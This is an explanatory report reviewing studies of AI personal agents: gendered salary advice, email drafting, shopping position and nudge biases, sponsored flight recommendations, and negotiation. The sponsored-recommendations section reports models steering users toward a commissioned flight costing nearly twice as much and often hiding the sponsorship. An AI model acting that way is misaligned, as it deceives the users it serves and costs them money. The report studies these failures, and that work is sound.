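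The total would be about $43,000 with Llama's gap and about $428,000 with Claude's. These are upper limits for each starting gap, because employers don't grant every request and users don't follow every suggestion. Born and colleagues did not test what people did with the advice.

Their results also cover only American jobs, requests in English and, in the larger study, stereotypically white names. They can't show whether the bias comes from the original training text, later training or something else. This bias runs in the opposite direction to the résumé results, where most recent models slightly favoured women. A woman could therefore do well with an employer's screening model while her own agent advises her to ask for less.

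Earlier models showed a similar pattern. Sorokovikova and colleagues asked four of them what salary to request for specialist jobs in Denver, stating the user's sex, ethnicity or migrant status. Of 400 comparisons between groups, 111 showed a significant difference. The researchers then combined the identities that had received the highest figures into a "male Asian expatriate" and those that had received the lowest into a "female Hispanic refugee". The expatriate got significantly higher suggestions in 35 of 40 tests. But when the models were given such identities and took a multiple-choice exam, only 2 of 720 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests, so an audit that checked only exam scores would have found almost no differences between groups.

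Financial advice can differ in what it covers as well as in its figures. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026) found that models gave men more complex tax and estate-planning advice, including advice on trusts, and gave women narrower suggestions for saving tax. A user who isn't told about trusts can't easily tell that the advice left trusts out.

### Drafts that follow the user's phrasing

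Agents write many of their users' emails, and the wording of a request can affect the draft. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters from WildChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations, and had GPT-4 rewrite each one in two styles. One style used features that linguists have found more often in women's writing: hedges such as "maybe", tag questions such as "isn't it?", warm adjectives, and "we" instead of "I". The other was direct, with neutral adjectives and "I".

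Four models then answered both versions. For emails and job applications, the softer requests generally produced drafts that were easier to read and less formal, with shorter words. The drafts did not differ significantly on automatic measures of politeness and confidence. There were only 27 resignation letters, too few to show much.

In a further test, Van Koevering and Field told GPT-4 to sign each draft with a typically male or female name. The name had virtually no effect on the drafts, but the style of the request still affected them. Hiding a user's name would therefore not remove the difference linked to style.

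It is less clear whether this harms anyone. Plainer emails are often better, and the study didn't measure what recipients thought of the senders. Some of the rewriting may also have changed what the user was asking for. One softer request began "Let's compose an email together", which could reasonably be read as an invitation to collaborate. Hedges appeared in only about 5 per cent of the WildChat material the researchers checked, and tag questions in less than 1 per cent, so requests that combine several of these features probably exaggerate how most people write. The models were also old by late 2026.

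The difference matters most when the draft is for someone who expects formal language. A user who types "maybe we could ask the landlord about the deposit?" to an agent is being casual with the agent, not with the landlord. Van Koevering and Field suggest training models to write for the document's audience instead of responding to the style of the request. The models already seemed to do this with politeness, since their drafts stayed equally polite even though the softer requests contained many more polite phrases.

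### Agents with an assigned identity

Some users ask an agent to write or act as them, which may give the model an identity to play. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (Cao, Sun and Yue, 2025) tested whether an assigned identity affects how well an agent works. The researchers told three models to take on one of 23 roles, such as a woman, a Muslim, a farmer or a person from Africa. The models played a card game, did simulated household tasks, shopped online, operated a computer and queried a database.

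The largest drop came in the card game, where DeepSeek-V3's score fell 26.2 points, from 71.2 with no role to 45.0 in the role of someone "from Africa". As a white person, it scored 77.0. The results did not consistently fit a stereotype, though. Qwen3-235B lost 23.8 points in the same game as a white person, and DeepSeek-V3 did slightly better at household tasks in the "from Africa" role than with no role.

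Part of the drop may come from playing any role at all. The runs without a role left out the opening exchange in which the model accepted one, and Cao and colleagues did not test a neutral role. GPT-4o-mini did worse in the card game under all six racial and regional roles, by 7 to 19 points, and worst as a person "from America".

Online shopping is the closest of these tasks to a personal agent's work, and no racial or regional role changed any model's shopping score by more than three points. The study shows that giving an agent an irrelevant identity can make it less reliable at some tasks, but not that agents work less well for African users, because the researchers gave the identities to the agents rather than to the users.

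### Why audits of advice disagree

Other researchers have found that the user's name makes almost no difference to the choices a model makes for them. In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) had six models choose on a user's behalf between $100 now and a larger sum later. The prompt gave the user one of 36 names, taken from Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment with employers. Differences between the models explained 97.9 per cent of the variation in how patient the choices were, and the name had no significant effect overall. When the researchers compared groups of names, they found no significant racial bias in any model and gender bias only in Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

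This result is consistent with the salary study, because a question about what to negotiate leaves much more room for assumptions about someone's family or career than a choice between two sums of money. It also shows that a model that gives women and men different career advice may still treat them alike in other decisions. In Fish and colleagues' task, users would have gained or lost more from their choice of model than from their name.

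The kind of clue a model gets about its user also matters. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) gave seven models six kinds of clue to a user's age, gender or ethnicity, and looked for differences between groups in 24 combinations of a task and a characteristic. When the clue was a name in the system prompt (the instructions a model reads before the conversation), they found significant differences in only 1 combination. They found them in 9 when the clue was real people's earlier conversations, and in 20 when users stated their own group.

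Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model may take a statement about who the user is as a request for tailored advice. Older users, for instance, got salary suggestions up to $5,000 higher and were told to see a doctor over 10 percentage points more often, but only when the prompt stated their age. Audits that rely on such statements may therefore exaggerate the bias users meet in ordinary conversations.

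Salary answers had correlations above 0.98 across all six kinds of clue, but that isn't strong evidence against a salary gap. A surgeon gets a higher figure than a clerk whatever the clue, and this alone pushes the correlation close to 1. Taking $5,000 off every woman's figure would hardly change the correlation.

Tonneau and colleagues counted how often changing the clue to a user's race or gender reversed the direction of a model's bias. They compared three models' advice on health, salaries and the law, for nine combinations of model and topic. In eight of the nine, the model appeared to favour Black users with one clue and white users with another, by more than chance would explain. Gender clues also produced reversals in eight of the nine. An audit using only one kind of clue would have found a different direction of bias from most clues in 32 per cent of cases for race and 23 per cent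 for gender.

Each clue about the user also changes the prompt in other ways. Earlier conversations make it longer and add new topics, and a dialect changes its grammar. How difficult the text was to read predicted the advice in all nine combinations. For GPT-5.2, each extra school grade of reading difficulty was associated with a salary suggestion $254 lower. Some apparent racial bias may therefore be a reaction to how a text is written. This would still disadvantage people who write that way, but developers would need to fix a different problem.

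The salary study holds up fairly well against this criticism, because Born and colleagues found a gap in the same direction whether they stated gender or signalled it through names and pronouns. However, they did not test earlier conversations or a long memory, which a personal agent mostly relies on. Their results are good evidence that these four models lean towards traditional roles, but they can't show how large the gap would be for someone who has used her agent for a year.

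### When tailoring helps and when it stereotypes

Women do, on average, value flexible work more than men, and men may value pay more, so one could argue that the models are predicting what their users want. Born and colleagues respond that applying a group average to someone who has said nothing about her own preferences is statistical discrimination, even if the average is correct. They also cite research in which women's stronger preference for family-friendly terms shrank once the long-term cost in pay was made clear. An agent that puts flexible hours first may be repeating a choice that women made with less information.

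If a user has told her agent that she collects her son at four, putting flexible hours first is the help she wants. But the same list relies on a stereotype if the agent has only her name to base it on.

Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, propose a stricter rule: a model should use someone's age or gender only when that person explicitly asks it to. They used synthetic voices to test eight models that take speech as input. Models that were better at tailoring answers to a speaker's gender on request also tended to stereotype more without being asked.

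Some models seemed fair only because they made little use of the voice. Qwen3-Omni recognised elderly speakers 88 per cent of the time but picked the stereotypical answer for them in 53 per cent of cases, close to an even split. When the prompt also stated that the speaker was elderly, it picked that answer in 85 per cent of cases. An agent could become biased in the same way once its memory contains the user's age, so a test with an empty memory may miss this bias.

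The rule can be too strict in medicine. Weeber and colleagues note that extreme tiredness with nausea is a sign of a heart attack in many women, though it may not be an emergency for most men. A woman who describes these symptoms to her agent is unlikely to think to ask for advice that takes her sex into account. Her sex is relevant to the answer here, whereas in a salary negotiation it is at best a weak guide to what she wants.

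Better memory could help an agent make this distinction. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) tests whether an assistant can tell when to ignore a stored preference, take it partly into account or let it determine the response. *HabitusMem* (2026) proposes recording how credible each preference is, where it applies, whether the user has changed or withdrawn it, and whether it matters to the current decision. With such a record, the agent would give more weight to "she asked for Fridays off in March" than to a guess based on her name, and it could avoid applying a preference about holidays to a job offer. When the memory contains nothing relevant, the agent can ask whether pay or flexible hours matter more to her before it drafts the request.

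## Choosing products and services

A user who asks for "a good desk lamp" has probably never told her agent anything about lamps. The agent could ask about price, size and brightness, but she delegated the errand partly to avoid such questions. If it doesn't ask, it has to choose a lamp based on a few words.

An agent asked to buy a lamp searches a shop, compares prices, ratings, reviews and descriptions, puts one lamp in the basket, and either pays or asks for approval. It would search for a cleaner in much the same way. The comparison often has no right answer, because one lamp is cheaper, another has better reviews, and the user never said which matters more. The choice then depends on the model's own tendencies, which may include picking products with a certain badge or position on the page.

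### A simulated shop

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) introduces a simulated online shop called ACES to measure these tendencies. The agent searches the shop for a product, takes a screenshot of the results and chooses one item. The results page always shows eight products in two rows of four. The listings came from Amazon and covered eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines. The researchers told the model in its prompt that the shopper had no particular requirements and asked it to pick something that would suit a typical person.

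They then made 500 versions of the page for each kind of product. In each version they shuffled the products and randomly changed their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They also attached three labels at random: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" (the shop's own recommendation) and a warning that only a few items remained. Because the order was random, good products were no more likely than bad ones to appear at the top, so if a model picked products at the top more often, their position was the cause.

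The analysis gives each product on a page a score, V:

V = β(place) + β(labels) + β(price) × ln(price) + β(rating) × rating + β(reviews) × ln(reviews) + θ

Each β is a weight that the researchers estimated from about 4,000 choices per model. The term θ stands for whatever else makes a particular product attractive, such as its brand or picture, and ln is the natural logarithm, which makes a 10 per cent price rise count the same for a cheap product as for an expensive one. The chance that the agent picks product j is its share of the total after an exponential turns every score into a positive number:

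P(j) = exp(Vⱼ) / [exp(V₁) + exp(V₂) + … + exp(V₈)]

Economists call this a conditional logit model and have long used it to study human shoppers. All three AI models in the main experiment were more likely to choose an option with a lower price, a better rating or more reviews, as a sensible person would be. Their response to price was also similar in size to published estimates for people.

### The effect of a place on the page

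For Claude Sonnet 4, the weight for the top row was 1.224, and the weights for the first three columns were −0.297, 0.557 and 0.416. The bottom row and the fourth column have weights of zero because they are the baselines.

Suppose all eight products are equally attractive, so that only their places differ. The second place in the top row then scores 1.224 + 0.557 = 1.781, and exp(1.781) is about 5.94. The first place in the bottom row scores −0.297, and exp(−0.297) is about 0.74. The same calculation for all eight places gives a total of about 22.02. The two chances are therefore:

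5.94 / 22.02 ≈ 27%

0.74 / 22.02 ≈ 3.4%

If place had no effect, each product would have a 12.5 per cent chance. The table gives the same calculation for every place and for the other two models, using weights from August 2025.

| Place | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, first | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, second | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, third | 23% | 12% | 20% |
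| Top row, fourth | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Bottom row, first | 3% | 13% | 9% |
| Bottom row, second | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| Bottom row, third | 7% | 4% | 14% |
| Bottom row, fourth | 5% | 4% | 12% |

The best position on a shop's page for one model can be a poor one for another. The shop can't correct for this by rearranging the page, because a layout that suits GPT-4.1 would bias Gemini in a different way.

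A position effect costs the user money when a better deal is in a position the model is less likely to choose. Suppose two lamps cost $40 and $32, and Claude Sonnet 4 would be equally likely to choose either one at the same price and in the same position. If the $40 lamp is second in the top row and the $32 lamp is first in the bottom row, the difference in position adds 2.078 to the $40 lamp's score, while its higher price subtracts only 1.623 × ln(40/32) ≈ 0.362. The model is then exp(1.716), or about 5.6, times as likely to choose the $40 lamp.

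Allouah and colleagues made a similar calculation for a move from the bottom row to the top. With Claude Sonnet 4, a seller who moved up could charge 113 per cent more and be just as likely to make the sale. The figure was 91 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 17 per cent for Gemini. The 113 per cent figure is partly an extrapolation, because about 95 per cent of the altered prices in the experiment were between roughly half and 1.8 times the original.

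The effect persisted when the researchers gave the models the same products as a plain text list, the form in which a shop might send data directly to an agent, so reading a screenshot did not cause it. Claude Sonnet 4's order of preference became simpler with the text list, falling almost steadily from top to bottom. An average product had about a 30 per cent chance of being chosen when listed first and 4 per cent when listed last.

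### Missed bargains

In another set of tests, the eight products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or had a slightly better rating. A model choosing at random would miss the better product 87.5 per cent of the time. The table shows how often each model missed it.

| Model | One item 1% cheaper | One item 10% cheaper | One item rated 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
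| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Newer models mostly made fewer mistakes, though Claude Sonnet 4 missed the better rating more often than its predecessor. Missing a 1 per cent discount costs little, but the models' explanations suggest a more serious weakness. Some models had not noticed any difference, while others noticed the lower price but dismissed it as a display error or an outdated listing, or said they had chosen the "standard" price.

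Claude Sonnet 4 never missed a 10 per cent discount here, but it would usually pick the $40 lamp over the $32 one. The lamps are different products, so the model has to weigh one description against the other. An option's position probably matters most when no option is clearly better, as is usual in a real shop.

### Attempts to instruct the bias away

Telling agents to ignore where a product appears did little to reduce their bias toward the top row when Allouah and colleagues tested it in September 2025. With the instruction, placement in the top row still multiplied a product's odds of selection by 2.8 for Claude Sonnet 4, down from about 3.5. The figure fell from 2.9 to 2.7 for GPT-4.1 and from 1.9 to 1.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

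Telling the agent that the user was sensitive to price changed its choices far more than warning it about the bias did. With this information, a 10 per cent price cut raised a product's odds of being chosen by 81 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4, 101 per cent with Gemini and 165 per cent with GPT-4.1. The shop's "Overall Pick" label lost nearly all its influence on Claude and GPT-4.1. A product's position on the page still mattered, but less. A user can therefore reduce the bias more by saying what she wants from a product than by warning the agent against it.

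An agent's maker could also shuffle the products before the model reads them. This would stop the bias from favouring the same sellers every time, but a user could still get a worse lamp because of an unlucky shuffle. Repeating the choice over several shuffles and picking the product chosen most often would help with this problem too, but would take more computing.

All these figures come from models that are now old. In the December 2025 revision of the paper, Allouah and colleagues report that agents had improved at simple tasks with one clearly best choice, but that strong position biases remained and varied between companies and model versions. A project poster by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues lists Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, and also reports position effects that differ between models.

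### Agents and human shoppers compared

People also favour the top of the page, so an agent could be biased and still shop better than its user. ACES had no human comparison group, so it can't show whether agents shop better than people. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, August 2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five models with data on real shoppers.

One study looked separately at two steps that ACES combines: which listings a shopper opens, and which of those the shopper buys. Agents opened more listings than people did. Both were less likely to open listings lower down, but the drop was smaller for agents. Unlike people, agents were least likely to open listings in the middle. This pattern is consistent with language models' known tendency to make less use of information in the middle of a long text.

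At the second step, position effects occurred mainly when the models were set to low reasoning effort and so generated little intermediate text before deciding. In every model that disadvantaged options in the middle positions, higher effort reduced the disadvantage. Allouah and colleagues had switched reasoning off because it makes an agent slow, so the large effects they found may overstate the bias of an agent that reasons at length about its options. Their results may still describe a cheap, fast agent quite well. Reasoning costs the provider money, and a user who pays a flat subscription usually can't tell how much of it the agent did before choosing a product.

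These results make delegation look better than ACES alone does, at least for finding products. An agent that opens more listings gives sellers on the second half of the page a chance that human shoppers might not. But *A Cue's Hidden Price* (October 2026) still found that agents' choices were strongly biased towards the first item, and it warns that any test based on those choices has to control for this bias.

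### Nudges

Shops also influence buyers with short messages such as "best seller". These are nudges, details of presentation that steer a choice without removing any options. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested nudges on agents by using software to intercept each web page and edit it before the agent read it.

In the main experiment, the agent had two product pages open and had to put one product in the basket. The researchers added a sentence under the title of the first product, the second or neither. They ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 models, using 50 pairs of similar products and ten sentences. The table shows one sentence of each kind and whether a careful buyer would have a reason to consider it.

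| Kind of nudge | Example | Useful to a careful buyer? |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The product is a review site's top pick | Yes, if it is true |
| Popularity | More than 50,000 customers have bought it | A little |
| Scarcity | It is available only for the next hour | Hardly, since it reveals nothing about quality |
| Drawback | It is a final sale with no returns | Yes |
| Incentive | It ships free | Yes, because it lowers the total cost |

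Thirty people recruited online made 50 choices each between the same products. Seeing a product first raised their chance of picking it by 4 percentage points, a better rating by 5, a lower price by 9.4 and a nudge by 9.9. For some models the effects were above 90 points, so a single detail could almost determine the purchase. Agents were often three to ten times as sensitive to these details as people were, or more.

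A strong response to price or ratings can be correct. If two products are otherwise alike, a good shopper should always take the cheaper one, so an effect of 90 points would be right. The people may have responded weakly to price because they weighed other features, or because they paid little attention to hypothetical purchases. The effect of order is clearer evidence of bias. The response to nudges is also worrying, because Cherep and colleagues found that the messages changed agents' choices even when the products had the same price and rating.

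The agents also followed descriptions of the user too rigidly. When the researchers added one, such as "on a tight budget", the agents treated it almost as an absolute rule. This fits the ACES result for price-sensitive users and shows the risk in that remedy. A user who mentions money once may get the cheapest lamp even if another costs a dollar more and has far better reviews.

The effects of different nudges are easier to compare when they are expressed as prices. Allouah and colleagues measured the effects of badges and ratings by how much more a seller could charge because of them. The "Overall Pick" label was worth a price rise of 92 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4, 65 per cent with GPT-4.1 and 138 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. An extra 0.1 in the rating was worth between 28 and 67 per cent. *A Cue's Hidden Price*, a newer paper, applied the same kind of measure to marketing messages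 and found that agents respond to some and not to others, in a pattern that only partly matches the human one. Advice that helps people resist advertising may therefore not cover the messages that influence their agents.

### The first offer

When an agent hires a plumber or orders from a restaurant, it may receive offers from businesses at different times rather than a fixed page of results. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market from Microsoft Research in which customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and pay for an offer.

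Every model tested strongly favoured the first offer it received. Answering quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality. This is a position effect based on when an offer arrives instead of where it appears on a page. A plumber who reads messages after finishing a job could lose work to a company whose software answers within a second, and the user might get worse repairs.

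The best models came close to the ideal result for customers only when the search had already found the right businesses. Results got much worse as the market grew. This weakens one of the main arguments for shopping agents, that software can look through more options than a person has time for. Wadi and Ma's agents did look at more options than people, but extra options help only if the model compares them properly.

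### Sponsored options

In ACES, a "Sponsored" label slightly reduced a product's chances of being chosen. If a model would otherwise choose a product 10 per cent of the time, the label lowered that rate to 8.9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, 8.0 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 7.9 per cent for Gemini. Advertising can still work on agents, because sellers usually pay for a better position on the page as well as a label. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row added 1.224 to a product's score, while the label subtracted only 0.135.

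Those advertisers paid the shop. The incentives are different when a seller pays the company that runs the agent, as would happen with Meta's planned fee for sales that Muse helps to complete. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Princeton and the University of Washington, tested how 23 models handle a conflict between the company's interests and the user's when helping users book flights. The instructions said the company earned a commission from certain airlines and encouraged the model to favour them, but left the decision to the model. Each model then had to recommend either a cheaper flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much.

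Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Rewording the instruction made no significant difference. The table shows the results for five of the newer models and how often each failed to disclose the sponsorship in a second test.

| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Did not disclose that a flight was sponsored |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
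| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

Claude recommended the expensive flight least often but was also the least open about sponsorship, so a model can do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

In the second test, the user had already chosen an airline that did not pay commission and asked the model to book it. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative 88 per cent of the time, and Grok did so every time. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stops, but the models misled users in other ways. When Grok mentioned a sponsored flight, it described that flight more favourably about 95 per cent of the time, and several weaker models left out the price. Wu and colleagues note that hiding a sponsorship may break American rules against deceptive advertising.

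Models also recommended the expensive flight more often to users who seemed well off (64 per cent on average) than to those who seemed poor (49 per cent). The two flights were otherwise equal, so rich users got nothing for the extra $300, though one can defend the difference because that sum matters less to them.

To find out what the models were responding to, Wu and colleagues described their choices with another logit model:

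log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra cost / user's wealth) + γ × commission

Here α is the model's basic tendency to recommend sponsored flights, β is its sensitivity to the user's cost, and γ is its sensitivity to the size of the company's commission. Most models had a moderate to high α and some sensitivity to the user's cost, but only a weak and inconsistent response to the commission. The instruction to favour certain airlines seems to have influenced recommendations more than the size of the commission did. Even when the user could afford only the cheaper ticket, models recommended the expensive one in 21 per cent of cases on average.

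More reasoning did not reliably protect users here, although it had reduced position effects in Wadi and Ma's study. It raised the rate of sponsored recommendations to well-off users by 17.5 percentage points. It lowered the rate for poorer users by 9 points on average, but that drop could be due to chance. A model that reasons longer may be better at working out who can afford to pay.

Telling the models to act only in the customer's interest helped with many of them, but often only partly. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini got worse, often recommending the sponsored flight more than 90 per cent of the time. A more specific request may work better. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models and found that a user's short request for a table, about thirty tokens (words or parts of words), removed the effect in all of them. A table puts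 the two prices side by side, which leaves less room for flattering descriptions. The request did not solve the problem of harmful sponsored products. In Wu and colleagues' test of such products, GPT-5.1 recommended a predatory lender 71 per cent of the time when a user's question made loans relevant.

A table also helps only if someone reads it. When an agent books the flight by itself, nobody sees the comparison, so the user would have to ask for the table before giving the agent permission to pay.

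People may not notice the influence even when they make the final choice themselves. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 participants, in which a chatbot that actively promoted randomly chosen e-books got many more people to pick them than ordinary placement in search results did. The researchers also offered participants a dollar in place of the book. Those the chatbot had persuaded were not significantly more willing to give up the book, so the experiments don't show that they ended up with books they valued less. Perhaps little was at stake with an e-book, whereas the loss from booking a flight at twice the price could be measured directly.

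Wu and colleagues controlled the commercial interest by writing it into the models' instructions. Their results show what models do when a company encourages them to favour sponsors, but are not evidence that any company selling personal agents gives them such encouragement.

### The price of the user's time

To choose well between flights, an agent needs to know roughly how much the user would pay to avoid an hour of waiting, because the cheapest flight may involve a night in an airport. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) asked models to decide on a user's behalf whether to accept money in return for extra walking, waiting, hunger or pain.

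The models disagreed widely about the right price for waiting. Some accepted very low offers, such as one euro for a ten-hour wait, which values the user's time at ten cents an hour. Models also turned down offers that required no waiting, including one of 1,000 euros. Small changes in wording, such as whether the question was in the first person, could alter a decision.

Refusing free money is plainly an error. The disagreement between models is harder to classify, because there is no correct price for an hour of someone else's time. A student may gladly wait six hours to save 40 euros, while a parent with a tired child may not. The choice should depend on the user, but in these experiments it depended heavily on the model, as it did in Fish and colleagues' test of choices between money now and money later.

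Users can tell their agent how much their time is worth. If a user values an hour at 20 euros, the agent can work out that a flight that is 40 euros cheaper but takes six hours longer isn't worth choosing, because the extra time costs her 120 euros. A vaguer instruction such as "keep it cheap" could lead the agent to choose the longer journey to save only five euros, given how rigidly the agents in Cherep and colleagues' study followed a mention of a tight budget.

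### Demand for a few products

Agents' combined purchases affect sellers. Allouah and colleagues tested how sales would be divided if agents did all the buying. They ran each model 1,000 times per kind of product, changing only the order of the products on the page. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a Fitbit Inspire in 45 per cent of the fitness watch trials, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose it in about 25 per cent. Some products, including staplers from Amazon Basics and Arrow, were never chosen.

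Concentration alone doesn't prove bias. All 1,000 requests were the same and gave no preferences, so a model that picked the best watch for a typical person would pick it every time. Agents that know their users' budgets and tastes would probably spread their purchases more widely. Still, the three models saw the same watches, and market shares differed greatly from model to model, so quality alone can't explain the results.

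A seller's market share can also fall sharply when the AI model is updated, even if the product stays the same. During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, and the researchers repeated the experiment with the same products and prices. The Fitbit Versa's market share fell by 25.1 percentage points, and a Kenmore washing machine's fell by 25.6. A different lamp and a different toilet paper became the most popular in their categories. The preview version had slightly favoured products in the bottom row, while the official release clearly favoured those in the top row. Gemini's preference for the top row grew further between August and September 2025, although the version name stayed the same.

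When a model is updated, the choices of every agent that uses it change the same day, so a small manufacturer could lose a quarter of the market overnight with no way to find out why.

Sellers can adapt to some extent by rewriting their listings. Allouah and colleagues had GPT-4.1 suggest a new title for one randomly chosen product of each kind, using only its real features. The new title had no significant effect in three-quarters of the tests, but could bring large gains in the rest. One mouse pad gained 21.8 percentage points with GPT-4.1 as the buyer after its new title mentioned early on that it was large, non-slip and waterproof. The same title brought a gain of 5.3 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and no significant gain with Gemini.

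Clearer titles can help buyers as well as sellers, but the mouse pad's gain came from competitors even though none of the products had changed. The researchers changed only one listing at a time, so the advantage might shrink if every seller rewrote their titles. Until then, it goes to sellers who can afford to test their titles on each model and retest them after every update.

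## Bargaining for the user

An agent buying a lamp from an online shop only has to choose one, because the price is fixed. The price of a used bicycle or a flat, or the amount due on a hospital bill, is often negotiable, so what the agent asks for, reveals and accepts affects the result. Every dollar it concedes goes to the other side.

### What an agent needs to know

To bargain well, an agent needs the user's limit, an estimate of the other side's limit, and a rule for when to concede or walk away. A buyer's limit is the highest price she would pay, and a seller's is the lowest he would take. The range between the two is called the zone of possible agreement.

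Suppose a user would pay up to $80 for a used bicycle and the seller would take $40. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a set of simulated negotiations, scores a buyer's agent by how much of that range it wins for the user:

share = (buyer's limit − price) / (buyer's limit − seller's limit)

At $50, the user gets (80 − 50) / (80 − 40), or 75 per cent of the available gain. At $78, she gets 5 per cent. Both agents followed the instruction "don't pay more than $80", and a user who sees only the final price can't tell that the agent that paid $78 did badly.

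The agent doesn't know that the seller would take $40, so it has to estimate the seller's lowest price from the prices of similar bicycles and from how quickly the seller lowers the price. The agent's own limit can also change. If another seller offers an equally good bicycle for $60, that limit should fall from $80 to $60.

### Poor deals within the user's limits

Microsoft had four models buy a product from a seller's agent. Nearly every negotiation ended in a deal, but the buyers' average share was at or near zero. GPT-4.1 neither gathered information nor pushed for a better price in 95 per cent of cases. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash bargained more carefully but still got poor results about 90 per cent of the time. The seller always opened above the buyer's limit, so an agent that accepted the first price within that limit would have gained almost nothing.

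Telling the agents to work hard for the user helped only partly. It raised GPT-5.4's score by 12 percentage points in purchases and 21 in scheduling, but barely changed GPT-4.1's. All the models did better at scheduling, although on average they still accepted meeting times closer to the other person's ideal than to the user's.

A generous budget can make an agent bargain less. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine older models, telling them to buy products at the lowest possible price within a budget. Average discounts were nearly 9 percentage points smaller at the most generous budget than at the tightest. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because an agent with little money can only complete deals at a large discount. But when the budget was 20 per cent above the retail price, four of the nine models sometimes paid more than retail, often after the seller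 asked about the budget and the agent revealed it.

In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) measured how much users lose when an agent reveals their limit, the worst deal they would accept. The other side in his simulated disputes and sales follows a fixed script, so he could add one sentence revealing the limit and leave everything else unchanged. That sentence reduced a simple rule-following agent's winnings from 70 per cent of the gain available to a careful negotiator to nothing, because the script then offered exactly the user's limit and never improved the offer. In one case, a language model disputing an internet bill asked for a $165 credit but threatened a formal complaint if the offer stayed below $145, and the company gave $145.

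The 17 language models that Liu tested revealed the user's limit in 2 to 80 per cent of negotiations, depending on the model. All but one revealed the limit more often than they broke it. Even against a cooperative opponent, they reached the right outcome without breaching the user's confidence, limit or authority only 38 per cent of the time on average. These were fairly small, downloadable models, and Liu's script exploits disclosures more fully than today's AI opponents usually do. But larger models can make the same mistake. According to *Loyal Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 disclosed a user's budget and lease constraints while negotiating a rental.

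### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents with real people and their own belongings. For a week in December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let Claude agents buy and sell for them. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices and in what style, and the agents' instructions came from these interviews. Each participant got $100 to spend. The agents posted listings and haggled on Slack, an office messaging service, without consulting anyone.

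Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants completed a survey before learning which market was real and how the markets differed. The real one used only Opus, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The comparison below therefore uses sales that agents agreed to but nobody carried out, so no one lost money by having Haiku.

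| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | Clearly more than chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | Yes |
| Deals completed per person | About 2 more | Yes |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | Narrowly not |
| User's satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher | No |

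Each price difference was about a fifth of the median sale price, $12, and about an eighth of the mean, $20.05.

Some items showed much larger differences. A lab-grown ruby went for $65 when Opus sold it and $35 when Haiku did. A broken folding bicycle, with the same seller and buyer, went for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. In one negotiation over the bicycle, both agents were Opus, and the buyer's agent said it could spend up to $100. Liu's scripted seller would have held out for the full $100, but the seller's agent asked for only $75. The buyer's agent offered $55, and they agreed on $65.

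Each person was assigned a model at random, but the deals that took place were not random, so some of Opus's advantage may have come from finding keen buyers rather than from haggling. Anthropic acknowledges that its estimates may be too high for this reason.

A good price also doesn't help a user who doesn't need the item. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic was impressed at how accurately Claude had guessed his taste, but the purchase was still an error, and asking him one question would have prevented it.

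The experiment was small, and its participants were volunteers who worked for the company that makes both models. They were trading with colleagues and spending money the company had given them. One asked his agent to make sure people thought of him as nice "and not a haggler". An agent working for a landlord or car dealer may bargain harder.

### Losses that users do not notice

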